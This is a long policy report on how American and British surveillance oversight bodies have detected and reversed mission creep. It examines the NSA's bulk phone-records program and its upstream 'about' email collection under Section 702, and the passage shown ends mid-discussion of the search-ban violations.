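# How well oversight bodies check the expansion of surveillance, and what oversight an AI compute registry would need

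## The oversight bodies and how to judge them

Mission expansion, also called mission creep or function creep, is the use of a surveillance power, or the data it yields, beyond the purposes, people or agencies originally approved. Courts, boards, inspectors and commissioners exist partly to prevent it, and since 2006 leaks, lawsuits and declassification have revealed enough American and British material to check how well they do. The same question arises for a compute registry, an official record of who holds advanced AI chips, where the chips are or who runs very large training jobs, because other agencies might want that information for their own purposes.

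### Expansion and plain rule-breaking

Suppose a city puts cameras on its ring road to read license plates and bill drivers for a congestion charge. The council approves the cameras only for billing. Two years later the police begin searching the stored plates for stolen cars, and then the welfare office asks for them to check whether claimants live where they say they do. Each step probably looked sensible to the official who took it, but the billing system is now also used for police work and benefit checks, even though the city has added no cameras.

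Suppose instead that a clerk in the billing office looks up his ex-wife's car, or that the office keeps plate records for ninety days when its rules allow thirty. Both are breaches, and the first is serious, but the cameras' purpose is still to bill drivers.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's order *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019) concerns a case of this second kind. In four applications to wiretap an American named Carter Page, FBI personnel made claims that their own files contradicted or failed to support, and withheld facts that hurt their case. The evidence was bad, but the FBI's stated purpose was still the one the power exists for, which is watching suspected agents of foreign powers.

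The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training, discipline and better software can reduce carelessness and abuse. But an expansion may break no rule if the people who write the rules have agreed to it, and then a compliance officer will find no violation. The two sometimes overlap. If the billing clerks look up plates for the police every day, against the rules, the breaches amount to a new purpose that nobody approved.

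### The FISA Court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, in 1978 to rule on government requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the federal district courts, and each serves part-time for at most seven years. According to the court, one judge is on duty each week. The government sends a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling, and a lawyer on the court's staff looks for weak points and writes them up. The judge can then approve the request, ask for more facts, hold a hearing, attach conditions or refuse.

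The government is usually the only party before the court. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, an overview by the American privacy group EPIC, notes that the target neither appears nor learns that the order exists. A company that receives an order can contest it, though few have.

Section 702, a 2008 provision, allows the collection of communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. No judge rules on each target. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit an annual certification, which names the categories of foreign intelligence they want to collect over the coming year. They also submit the rules that the agencies promise to follow. The most important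 of these for Americans are the minimization procedures, which govern how an agency may use, keep and pass on what it has collected, with extra restrictions on information about Americans. Other procedures cover how agencies choose targets and how they run queries, which are searches of data they already hold.

A judge tests the whole package against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches. If it fails, the government must correct the fault within 30 days or stop. The court says it has found such faults three times, and every Section 702 application it has decided since 2015 has involved a substantive change. The certification is the most useful document in the system for checking mission expansion, because it puts the purpose in writing and a judge must review it each year.

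The surveillance court's chief judge, Reggie Walton, told the Washington Post in a written statement that the court "is forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it receives. He wrote that it had no capacity to investigate noncompliance, and that in this it resembled any other court enforcing its orders. The Japan Times (2013) also carried the statement. ABA Journal's *Surveillance court chief says it must rely on government* contrasts Walton's account with President Obama's remark that the judges were "empowered to look over our shoulder". Obama said this at a news conference in June 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked details of the National Security Agency's programs.

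That last comparison is only partly right. Judges in ordinary criminal cases also approve wiretaps after hearing only one side, but a defendant can often challenge the wiretap later and has strong reason to look for flaws. Few targets of foreign-intelligence surveillance get that chance. ODNI counts six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it intended to use certain FISA information.

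The court requires the government to report every identified compliance incident. It can also demand special reports, hold hearings, and end, change or limit the government's authority if the answers are poor. All of this depends on an official noticing a problem and reporting it. In the Page matter, the government first applied in October 2016, but the court didn't learn of most of the misstatements until December 9, 2019, when the government filed a report by the Justice Department's inspector general. The judges had been relying on what they call a "heightened duty of candor", which requires a party that faces no opponent in court to disclose unfavorable facts as well.

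In 2015, Congress tried to give the government something like an opponent in the FISA courts. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) recounts that critics had argued after the Snowden leaks that judges heard too little about privacy. Congress responded by providing for an amicus, an outside lawyer or technical expert appointed by the court to present arguments that the government might not make. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the court to appoint one when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, and when the court reviews Section 702 certifications. The court can decline if it finds the appointment inappropriate or, for certifications, likely to cause undue delay. The amicus may address only the issues that the court chooses, and sees only the material that the court considers relevant. An amicus can therefore contest a new purpose that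 the government has presented to the judges, but has no means of looking for one that the government hasn't presented.

The Justice Department's National Security Division does most of the checking. Its lawyers prepare the FBI's applications to the court. They also review every targeting decision by the National Security Agency and, under a 2024 law, must audit every FBI query about an American in Section 702 data within 180 days. The court receives notice of the incidents these reviews find. The division is therefore both the government's advocate before the court and the court's main source of information about what the government has done wrong. This arrangement works tolerably when the evidence is in a log file, but it worked badly in the Page case, where FBI personnel misled the division and, through it, the judges.

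### The privacy board and the inspectors general

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the privacy board) grew out of the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001. The inquiry found that no government office was responsible for reviewing how all the new counterterrorism measures affected liberty, according to the board's *History and Mission*. Congress came close to describing mission expansion when it gave its reasons for having a board in the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2000ee*. One stated aim was to hold the government to "the purposes for which the powers were given".

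The president appoints the board's five members, with the Senate's consent, for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and three make a quorum. The board may read any relevant executive-branch record, including classified ones, and interview any official, but it may not examine covert action. If an agency refuses access, the board can complain only to the agency's head, who must provide it. The board must ask the Attorney General for a subpoena to obtain a private company's papers, and the Attorney General may decline in writing.

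After reading all this material, the board can advise and publish, but it cannot order anything. Congress did require it to list in its regular reports each proposal that the executive carried out against its advice, so ignoring the board has at least some consequence. The board's remit is also narrow, since it covers action against terrorism and not surveillance in general. James (2026) reports in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that President Trump fired two members without cause, which shows that the board's membership is fragile.

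An inspector general audits and investigates a single department from inside it, and reports to its head and to Congress. In a large department such as Justice, the president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice. Inspectors general work from the department's own files and can question its staff, but they almost always do so after the event, and they cannot shut a program down. Unlike a FISA Court judge, they can send people to compare an official's sworn claims with the documents behind them, which is how they uncovered the errors in the Page applications.

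### The British bodies

In Britain, one body handles both approval and inspection. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office, IPCO, employs both judges and inspectors. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioner and the other Judicial Commissioners, all of them current or former senior judges. For the more intrusive powers, a minister first decides on a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner must then approve it, a process known as the double lock. Anderson (2023), a senior barrister whom the British government commissioned to write the *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, writes that IPCO also provides "technical and judicial oversight" of how agencies use their powers. In principle, this should make the judges less dependent on what applicants tell them, because IPCO's inspectors can read the agency's records.

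The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a separate court created in 2000, hears complaints from anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance by a public body. Complainants do not first have to prove that the surveillance took place. The tribunal can examine secret evidence, quash a warrant, order an agency to destroy records and award compensation. However, it acts only on complaints, and people seldom know that an agency has been watching them. The nearest American counterpart is a redress scheme that a 2022 executive order set up for people in qualifying countries.

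| Body | Who appoints | What it can see | When it acts | Can it stop surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Court | Chief Justice | What the government files, and its answers to questions | Before; yearly for Section 702; after reported breaches | Yes |
| Privacy board | President and Senate | Executive-branch records, except on covert action | Mostly after; also advises on proposals | No, recommends |
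| Inspector general (large departments) | President and Senate | The department's files and staff | After | No, reports |
| IPCO | Prime Minister | Warrant applications; agency records on inspection | Before and after | Yes, by refusing a warrant; inspectors recommend |
| UK tribunal | The monarch | Evidence on the complaint, including secret evidence | After a complaint | Yes |
| National Security Division | President and Senate, for its head | FBI query records, NSA targeting records | Before, as the government's lawyer; after, as auditor | Only by declining to file; otherwise reports |

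### Four questions for each case

Formal powers are a poor guide to results, so each case of expansion has to answer the same four questions:

1. Who detected it?
2. How long after it began?
3. What changed as a result?
4. Did the change narrow the surveillance, or legalize it?

Detection means the moment when someone outside the operating unit learns of an expansion or a breach. An analyst telling a supervisor in the same unit doesn't count. It matters who the outsider is. If a court learns of a violation because the government reported it, the court has gained useful information but shouldn't be credited with finding the violation. Secrecy often creates two detection dates, because the public learns later than the overseer, sometimes by years.

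Reversal means that the expanded practice ends. New forms, training courses and approval steps do not count, and neither does a law that permits the practice. This is a demanding standard. A legislature that openly debates a wider purpose and votes for it is arguably doing its job, but the surveillance is no smaller afterwards, so it would be odd to count the outcome as a success for containment.

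A dispute over who must help with Section 702 collection shows why the last question should be asked separately. In 2022 an unnamed company challenged a government directive. The FISA Court sided with the company, and the court's appeal court agreed in 2023. A year later Congress widened the definition of a service provider. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy that favors renewing the program, defends the change as a repair to a ruling that had left out important intermediaries. It also relays the Justice Department's assurance that the government applies the new definition only to those intermediaries. Even on this favorable account, a real limit set by the courts lasted about two years.

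Approvals and violations are easier to count, and officials publish plenty of figures on both. Approval counts depend heavily on where the counting starts. The Attorney General's statistics mostly leave out requests that the government rewrote or dropped after a judge objected to the draft. The federal courts' administrative office includes them, and of 637 applications for wiretaps and searches in 2023 and 2024, it recorded 29 denials in full or part and 135 substantial modifications. Neither set of statistics shows whether the purpose of the power has grown. In 2025, for example, the FISA Court issued three orders on Section 702 certifications, including one denial. The denial concerned a new certification for intelligence on the international drug trade, a subject that Congress had added to the law in 2024. The judge accepted the new purpose but wanted tighter wording in the rules on Americans'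 information. The government supplied it, and the court approved the certification seven weeks later.

Violation counts have a different weakness, since they rise when auditors look harder and fall when the definitions leave a practice out. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the privacy board's staff put the FBI's compliance with its query rules at 98.5 percent, but the FBI had also been using a filter to narrow results to particular people, which nobody originally treated as a separate query. Violation counts also miss expansions that have become lawful. An agency that fully complies with the drug certification will report no violations under it, even though that certification is the first under Section 702 devoted to drugs.

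## Bulk collection of American phone records, 2006 to 2020

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk in the autumn of 2001, under a secret order that President George W. Bush issued after the September 11 attacks. The records listed each call's phone numbers, date, time and length, but not what anyone said. For more than four years the president alone authorized the collection, renewing it every month or two. In May 2006 the government asked the FISA Court to approve it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations.

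Press coverage contributed to this move. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the New York Times revealed a different part of Bush's program in December 2005, the interception of international calls and emails. The story worried the phone companies that were supplying the call records, and USA Today reporters were already looking into those records. The government therefore wanted a court order compelling the companies to help.

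### How every call became relevant

In April 2005, a Justice Department official told a House subcommittee that judges had granted 35 requests under Section 215, for such things as driver's licenses, apartment leases and credit card records. Congress amended the section in March 2006 to require that applications give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Soon afterward, the government applied for a much broader order, under which certain phone companies would give the NSA their records of nearly all calls, including local ones, every day for ninety days.

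The government's argument that all these records were relevant went roughly as follows. Terrorists use telephones, so some of their calls must be in the companies' records, but investigators don't know which ones. The NSA can find them by contact chaining, in which an analyst starts from a suspect's number, called the seed, and looks up the numbers in contact with it, then the numbers in contact with those. This works best if the NSA already holds everybody's records, including old ones, when a suspect's number turns up. The whole collection is therefore necessary to find the few calls that matter, so all of it is relevant.

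The court allowed three steps, or hops, from the seed. If every number had contact with 100 others, with no overlap, one seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly had accepted similar reasoning in July 2004, when she approved the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as the "to" and "from" lines of emails, under another part of the surveillance law. The government's lawyers relied heavily on her opinion as a precedent. The NSA seriously violated the court's orders in the internet program too, and ended it after several years because it had proved of limited value.

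The precedent didn't fit very well. The email program drew on channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorist messages, whereas the phone program collected almost everything. Congress had also designed the email statute for capturing communications as they happen, while Section 215 covered records that a business already holds. The privacy board found that the government's legal memorandum discussed neither point. The memorandum also omitted Section 215's provision that the records should go to the FBI, not the NSA, and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which forbids phone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances that don't include a Section 215 order. The government didn't raise the problem with that Act with the court until late 2008.

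An opposing lawyer would probably have raised all of this, but the court heard only from the government. The memorandum is dated May 23, 2006, and Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day, though he may have seen a draft earlier. Much of his ten-page order concerned how the NSA must handle the records, and he wrote no opinion explaining why the law allowed the NSA to have them.

With approval, and without anyone breaking a rule, a power to obtain records for a particular FBI investigation had become a standing collection of the nation's call records by another agency. The surveillance itself didn't grow that day, since the NSA kept receiving the same records. In terms of the four questions, the 2006 order legalized an expansion that had begun in 2001. Howard's order even narrowed what analysts could do with the records. They could search only from a number for which there was "reasonable,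 articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups, and the NSA had to destroy records after five years.

The privacy board later called the government's reading circular, because the government could make all records relevant by inventing a tool that needs to search them all. Terrorists also open bank accounts, rent cars and borrow library books, so the same argument would cover those records. The board added that the law refers to "an" investigation, whereas the government listed many terrorist groups in its applications and claimed that all the phone records were relevant to all the investigations into them. The board's reading seems to fit the words of the law better. Under the government's reading, it is hard to name a large set of records that the relevance test would exclude.

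### Approval in secret

No public court examined this interpretation for seven years. The orders were classified, and Section 215 barred the companies that received them from telling anyone, so customers didn't know about the program and couldn't sue over it. The FISA Court renewed its permission about every ninety days, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the collection until Judge Claire Eagan wrote one on August 29, 2013. A redacted version became public within a month, when the program was already front-page news.

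The government defended the program by arguing that the proper overseers had always known about it. Judges had approved it repeatedly under presidents of both parties. Before Congress voted in 2010 and 2011 to extend Section 215, the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses had received briefings and copies of the first application and order. The government argued that by extending the law without changing it, Congress had adopted the court's interpretation.

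Much of this is true. The administration also prepared a five-page paper for members outside those committees, who could read it in a secure room but not copy it or take their notes away. It stated that the orders covered "substantially all" calls handled by the companies concerned, including calls within the United States. A careful reader would have understood what was happening. But it contained no legal analysis, and in 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't pass the paper on to the rest of the House. The privacy board concluded that Congress could hardly have adopted an interpretation that no judge had yet written down and that most members could not read.

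Members who understood the program and disliked it could do little about it either. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in May 2011 that Americans would be angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying what the interpretation was.

At least fifteen judges renewed the order, by the count of board member Elisebeth Collins Cook, but their approvals were not independent tests of it. Each judge heard only one side and could rely on earlier approvals, as one explicitly did at the worst moment in the program's history.

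### The alert list

That moment came in early 2009. The most important rule in the court's orders was the one on suspicion, because it kept the NSA's analysts from looking through everyone else's calling history. But before the court had any role, the NSA had built software called the alert list, which compared each day's incoming phone records with thousands of numbers that interested the analysts and notified them of any match. After May 2006, the NSA kept running it on the records it now received under court order.

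Judge Reggie Walton's *Order* (2009) for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, dated March 2, reports that the list held 17,835 phone numbers on January 15, 2009. Of these, 1,935, or about 11 percent, met the court's standard. The software did not build contact chains from the other numbers, so the intrusion was smaller than a full search. But the NSA was using the records every day in a way that the court had forbidden.

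Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division found the problem after the alert list came up at an NSA briefing on the program that they attended on January 9, 2009. They emailed the NSA the same day to check that they had understood it correctly, and notified the court on January 15. The NSA tried to repair the software, failed, and shut the alert list down. The practice had gone on under the court's orders for two years and almost eight months.

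The court had asked for regular reports about the alert list and had been receiving them since August 2006, but they were wrong. In the first, the NSA told the judges that every foreign number on the list had met the standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted it had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". None of them corrected it, and the NSA repeated the false claim in every later report through December 2008. The NSA blamed confusion over terms and admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

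It also explained that some staff had thought the court's limits applied only to "archived" data, not to records on their way into the database. Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", since the NSA decided when to archive a record and so could have avoided the limits whenever it liked.

People found more violations once they started looking. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, without realizing which database they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software, but two analysts then did much the same with 280 numbers. A second automated tool had been searching with unapproved numbers since May 2006. In June 2009 the government reported that the NSA had put search results, including unmasked information about Americans, into a database open to other intelligence agencies. This violation came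 closest to mission expansion, because it gave the data to agencies that hadn't gone through the required checks.

Walton severely restricted the NSA's searches. From March 2, 2009, the agency could search the records for intelligence only if the court approved each number. If someone's life was in imminent danger, it could search without approval, but the government had to notify the court by the end of the next business day. Walton wrote that the court's safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The NSA's director had already ordered a full technical review, and Walton told the government to report the results and explain the program's value.

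But Walton let the collection continue. He acknowledged that nearly all the records concerned people under no investigation, and that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. He didn't stop it because the government had sworn repeatedly that the program was vital, and because earlier decisions of the court had found it lawful if the NSA followed the rules. On September 3, 2009, six months after restricting access, he let the NSA choose its own search numbers again, under more detailed rules.

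The court enforced its rules, but it had also approved the expansion. For six months the NSA lost the power to decide whose records to open, which is a much stronger sanction than a training course. But the enforcement concerned only the program's conditions, not whether the program should exist. The Justice Department lawyers who found the breach worked for the department that had asked for the collection, and Walton had signed the latest renewal himself, so none of them had much reason to reconsider whether the NSA should hold the records.

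The government told Walton that the program had produced 275 reports to the FBI in nearly three years, and cited three preliminary investigations that the FBI had opened as a result. He replied that opening a preliminary investigation didn't seem particularly significant, and he asked for a better account of the program's value. In August 2009, the directors of the NSA, which ran the program, and the FBI, which used its leads, responded with claims that nobody outside the two agencies had yet checked.

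The public learned of the episode when the 2009 orders were released, more than four years after the court had found out. The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps an archive of intelligence documents, dates the release to September 10, 2013.

### The leak and the privacy board

On June 5, 2013, the Guardian revealed the phone-records program, using documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days, thirteen senators from both parties asked the privacy board to investigate. The board had been in no position to find the program earlier because it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman, David Medine, took office a week before the story appeared.

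The privacy board published its report in January 2014, after classified briefings, a demonstration at the NSA and two public meetings. It concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. The majority, Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, gave four reasons why Section 215 did not apply: the records had no link to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, they were not relevant in any meaningful sense, the law did not provide for daily delivery of future records, and it allowed only the FBI to receive records. The majority also found that the program violated the Electronic Communications Privacy Act.

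The board then tested the program's value by reviewing the government's best examples. Intelligence officials had listed 54 successes for their surveillance programs, 12 of which involved the phone records. For each of the 12, the board examined what the records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular people's records. A case could count under more than one heading.

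| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
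| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway to defend the program. The decisive lead in that case was an intercepted email to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI then identified the sender with an ordinary demand for records. The bulk phone records only corroborated information about an accomplice investigators already knew about.

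Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, thought this was the wrong test. She saw the archive's benefit as its immediate availability in the next emergency, and thought a program could be worth having before it had stopped an attack. She has a point, because 12 cases can't show that the archive would never have mattered. But her argument would justify keeping almost any large set of records, and the board found no tangible benefit from the archive's speed in the urgent cases where it should have helped most.

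Brand also considered the government's interpretation of the law reasonable and thought the courts should settle the question. Cook agreed that the law permitted the program, which she regarded as a good-faith effort to put a controversial practice under the oversight of judges and Congress. Both worried that condemning the program years later would make intelligence officers timid. But Cook accepted that the government had failed to show that the program justified the risks to privacy, and all five members, including Brand and Cook, wanted to cut the third hop and shorten how long the NSA kept the records.

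Brand's dissent also contains the best case for the earlier oversight. The government had reported the 2009 violations itself, and the court had supervised the repairs, years before any leak. "Existing oversight mechanisms worked", she wrote. She was largely right about the violations, if one accepts a delay of more than two years. But this doesn't address the majority's complaint about what the NSA had been doing with the court's permission.

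President Obama's own review panel reached a similar view in December 2013. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the collection, quotes the panel's conclusion that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks". Obama cut the permitted search from three hops to two in January 2014. The collection continued because neither the board nor the panel could order anyone to stop it.

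### The courts and Congress act in public

The leak also made it possible to challenge the program in ordinary courts. The American Civil Liberties Union could now point to a published order covering its own phone company, and it sued. In December 2013 a federal trial judge held in *Klayman v. Obama* that the program was probably unconstitutional. Eleven days later another federal trial judge, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, found it lawful and adopted the FISA Court's reasoning on relevance.

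The ACLU appealed, and on May 7, 2015, a three-judge appeals panel in New York ruled unanimously that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The judges held that records must be relevant to a particular investigation, and that a general store of data for future investigations did not qualify. They also rejected the claim that Congress had approved the government's interpretation by extending the law. They did not decide whether the program was constitutional. They chose not to order an immediate halt because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating a replacement.

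Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. The act banned bulk collection under Section 215, left the records with the phone companies, and required the government to use a specific search term, such as a phone number, in every request. It also created the amicus, who later influenced disputes over Section 702, and required the government to publish significant FISA Court opinions as far as secrecy allowed. The FISA Court let the old program run for a six-month transition, and the NSA stopped collecting in bulk at the end of November 2015.

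This counts as a reversal even by a strict standard, because the NSA no longer received the whole country's phone records. The reversal came about two and a half years after the leak and nine and a half years after Howard's order.

The layers of oversight did a good deal once the program became public in 2013. Senators asked for an investigation, the privacy board tested the government's claims, an appeals court rejected its legal theory, and Congress changed the law. Several of the people involved had been in a position to act earlier, and a few had known everything they needed to know, but they could not discuss the program openly or take advice from outsiders. That changed when a contractor broke the law by leaking it. An oversight system that needs an illegal leak before it can consider the main question has a serious gap, however well its parts work afterwards.

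### The replacement program

Under the new law, the government had to show the FISA Court reasonable suspicion that a particular phone number or other search term was linked to international terrorism. The phone companies then supplied the records of everyone in contact with it, and of everyone in contact with those people. This was far narrower than collecting everything, but it still brought in a large number of records. The NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's second report on phone records, published in 2020. These counts include duplicates and telemarketers' numbers.

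In 2018 the government obtained 14 court orders, and the privacy board noted that these brought in records on more than 19 million different phone numbers. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the program, calculates an average of at least 484,313 numbers for each target, allowing for targets carried over from the year before. POGO acknowledges that robocalls probably inflate the figure and that the old program was much bigger, since a single order to one large company had covered over 100 million people.

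Under the new arrangement, the companies sometimes sent the NSA records that it had no right to receive. In 2018, after its analysts noticed irregularities, the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the act. The privacy board credited the NSA with considerable effort to fix such errors, but found that they kept recurring.

The NSA suspended the program in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against its cost and its problems with compliance and data quality, the privacy board reported. The board had begun its review shortly before, while the program was still active. By the end of the review, the NSA had also decommissioned the equipment that gathered the records, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*.

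The program produced little new intelligence for its cost of more than $100 million over three years. Setzer's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (2020) relays the board's finding that 15 intelligence reports had drawn on the records and that only two of them contained information the FBI didn't already have. One led agents to vet a person and drop the matter, and the other contributed to the program's single significant investigation.

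The agency that ran the replacement program, rather than the court or the board, ended it after legal limits and faulty data had made it expensive and troublesome to operate. The Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the authority permanently, but senior members of both parties wanted to end it, according to FCW, a trade publication on government technology. Congress moved the expiry date from December 2019 to March 15, 2020, and then let the authority lapse. Section 215 had also been due to expire in 2010 and 2011, and Congress extended it both times, with most members voting without having seen the court's orders.

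## The NSA's collection of messages that mention a target, 2008 to 2024

The FISA Court let the NSA keep collecting phone records in bulk even after finding serious violations. It had more effect on a smaller NSA program under Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications. For years this program also collected emails between people inside the United States, some of which had nothing to do with any foreign target. The court learned of this two years before the Snowden leaks, and the NSA stopped this collection in 2017.

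### How a domestic email gets collected

The NSA gets most of its Section 702 internet messages from service providers, which hand over the communications of particular accounts. It intercepts the rest as they cross the internet's main cables, a method called "upstream" collection. Judge John Bates described the system in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011. The NSA was then acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 9 percent of them upstream.

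Upstream equipment searches the traffic for selectors, such as a target's email address. Until 2017 it collected messages to or from a selector, and messages between other people that contained one. The second practice is called "about" collection.

Suppose a woman in Chicago emails her brother in Boston and includes the email address of a hotel owner in Istanbul who is an NSA target. The law doesn't allow the NSA to collect messages it knows are purely domestic, so the agency uses filters to exclude them. But internet traffic often takes indirect routes. If the woman's email passes through a foreign server, or over an international link that the NSA monitors, the filters can fail to recognize it as domestic, and the NSA then collects it.

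The problem is worse because the NSA's equipment captures "transactions", sets of data packets that a computer reads as a unit, and one transaction can hold many messages. Suppose the brother keeps his mailbox on a foreign server, which sends him twenty emails at once when he opens it. If one of them contains the hotel owner's address, the NSA gets all twenty, including the ones from his doctor and his landlord.

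### What the government told Bates

In April 2011 the government asked the court to renew its yearly certifications. On May 2, in a letter to Bates that it called a clarification, it revealed for the first time that upstream collection took in whole transactions, which could contain several messages. The NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved a Section 702 certification in 2008. The judges thought they had approved the collection of separate messages to or from targets, plus certain categories of "about" messages. The NSA was also collecting unrelated messages in the same transactions, and "about" messages outside the approved categories.

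Bates sent the government written questions and then follow-up questions, told Justice Department officials in July that he still had serious concerns, and held a hearing in September. He extended his deadline three times, and under the statute the collection continued while he decided. The government made its first set of answers public only after a New York Times reporter requested them in 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive at the University of Michigan.

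He was plainly annoyed, and wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection program. One of the earlier disclosures concerned the 2009 phone-records breach. Until NSA staff examined a sample that summer, the government had also maintained that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream collection.

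### Counting the domestic messages

The staff drew 50,440 transactions at random from the 13.25 million that the NSA had collected upstream in the first half of 2011. About 90 percent contained a single message. The other 5,081 were bundles, and ten of these contained at least one wholly domestic message that had no connection to a target. The staff couldn't tell whether another 224 did. The NSA estimated from this sample that it was collecting between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles with such a message each year.

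Bates then asked about the single messages, which the staff had set aside without checking whether they were domestic. The NSA looked again but gave him no estimate, saying only that domestic messages should be no more common among single messages than among the bundles. Bates therefore applied the rate for the bundles, 10 in 5,081 or 0.197 percent, to the roughly 11.9 million single messages. This gave about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year.

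The estimate of tens of thousands of domestic messages a year is mostly an upper limit, which Bates calculated from ten bundles and an NSA assurance. It could be much too high or much too low, but only the NSA could have produced a better figure.

Bates also concluded that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of other messages that were not wholly domestic but involved Americans or people in the United States and had no connection to a target. At least 1.3 million bundles a year came from the accounts of people abroad who weren't targets. If one in a hundred of those bundles held a single message of this kind, those bundles alone would account for more than 10,000 such messages a year.

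### The 2011 ruling

The statute bars the NSA from intentionally collecting a message if it knows, at the time of collection, that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States. The government argued that it collected domestic messages by accident. Bates disagreed, because the equipment was working as designed and the NSA now knew that it would collect such messages. He still upheld the NSA's targeting rules, because the equipment couldn't detect that any particular message was domestic when it captured it, but he wrote that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the law. Under his reading, the NSA may lawfully collect more domestic messages if its equipment is worse at detecting them.

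Bates was stricter about how the NSA would handle the messages after collecting them. Under the NSA's proposed rules, analysts would check only the messages in a bundle that they wanted to use. If they noticed a domestic message, they would delete the bundle. Otherwise it would stay in the database for at least five years with no warning label, and the next analyst to open it would have to repeat the check. Bates found that these rules would let the NSA keep far more information about Americans than the statute allowed.

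He also found that it violated the Fourth Amendment. In his view, the government didn't need a warrant for this kind of collection, but it still had to act reasonably, so he weighed the need for intelligence against the intrusion. He accepted that the need was of the highest order and that upstream collection obtained valuable messages the NSA couldn't get elsewhere. But only about 5 percent of the NSA's Section 702 internet collection was in dispute, and the unrelated messages in a bundle were unlikely to contain any intelligence. Earlier rulings had tolerated the "incidental" collection of Americans' messages, but those cases involved Americans communicating with a target, not Americans whose messages had traveled in the same bundle as someone else's.

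Bates gave the government 30 days to correct the rules or stop collecting bundles, except those in which the target was the person using the account. The government revised the rules, and on November 30, 2011, Bates approved them, saying the new version had "adequately corrected the deficiencies", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The new rules required the NSA to segregate the riskiest bundles and let only specially trained analysts open them. The NSA could generally keep bundles for two years, down from five, and its analysts could not search upstream internet data using an American's name, email address or other identifier.

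None of this reduced what the NSA collected. As the national-security law site Lawfare points out, Bates didn't object in principle to the collection of bundles, which he considered unavoidable with the existing technology. His October opinion even loosened an important rule that had effectively kept the NSA from searching any Section 702 data using Americans' identifiers. The NSA could now search all of that data this way except the upstream internet data. The public couldn't read the opinions until the Director of National Intelligence declassified them on August 21, 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

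### The search ban fails

The ban on searching upstream data was important because it barred analysts from looking up Americans in the part of the collection most likely to contain their irrelevant messages. The NSA's inspector general checked whether analysts were obeying it. The review covered only the first three months of 2015, some of the NSA's systems, and the identifiers of Americans whom the agency already had separate authority to target, but it still found that analysts had broken the ban. The NSA's compliance office found more violations later in 2015 and in 2016, and the early results suggested that the problem was widespread in every period either office examined.

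Outsiders can't judge the scale because the published opinion blacks out the numbers of analysts and searches, as Lawfare notes. The opinion leaves one percentage visible, for a related breach that also involved searches using the identifiers of Americans the NSA was already targeting. The NSA estimated that about 85 percent of the searches it examined from one search tool had broken its rules.

The NSA mostly blamed human error. But some of its tools searched several databases at once and included the upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. Judge Rosemary Collyer, who was reviewing the certifications that year, thought analysts should have had to opt in to including it.

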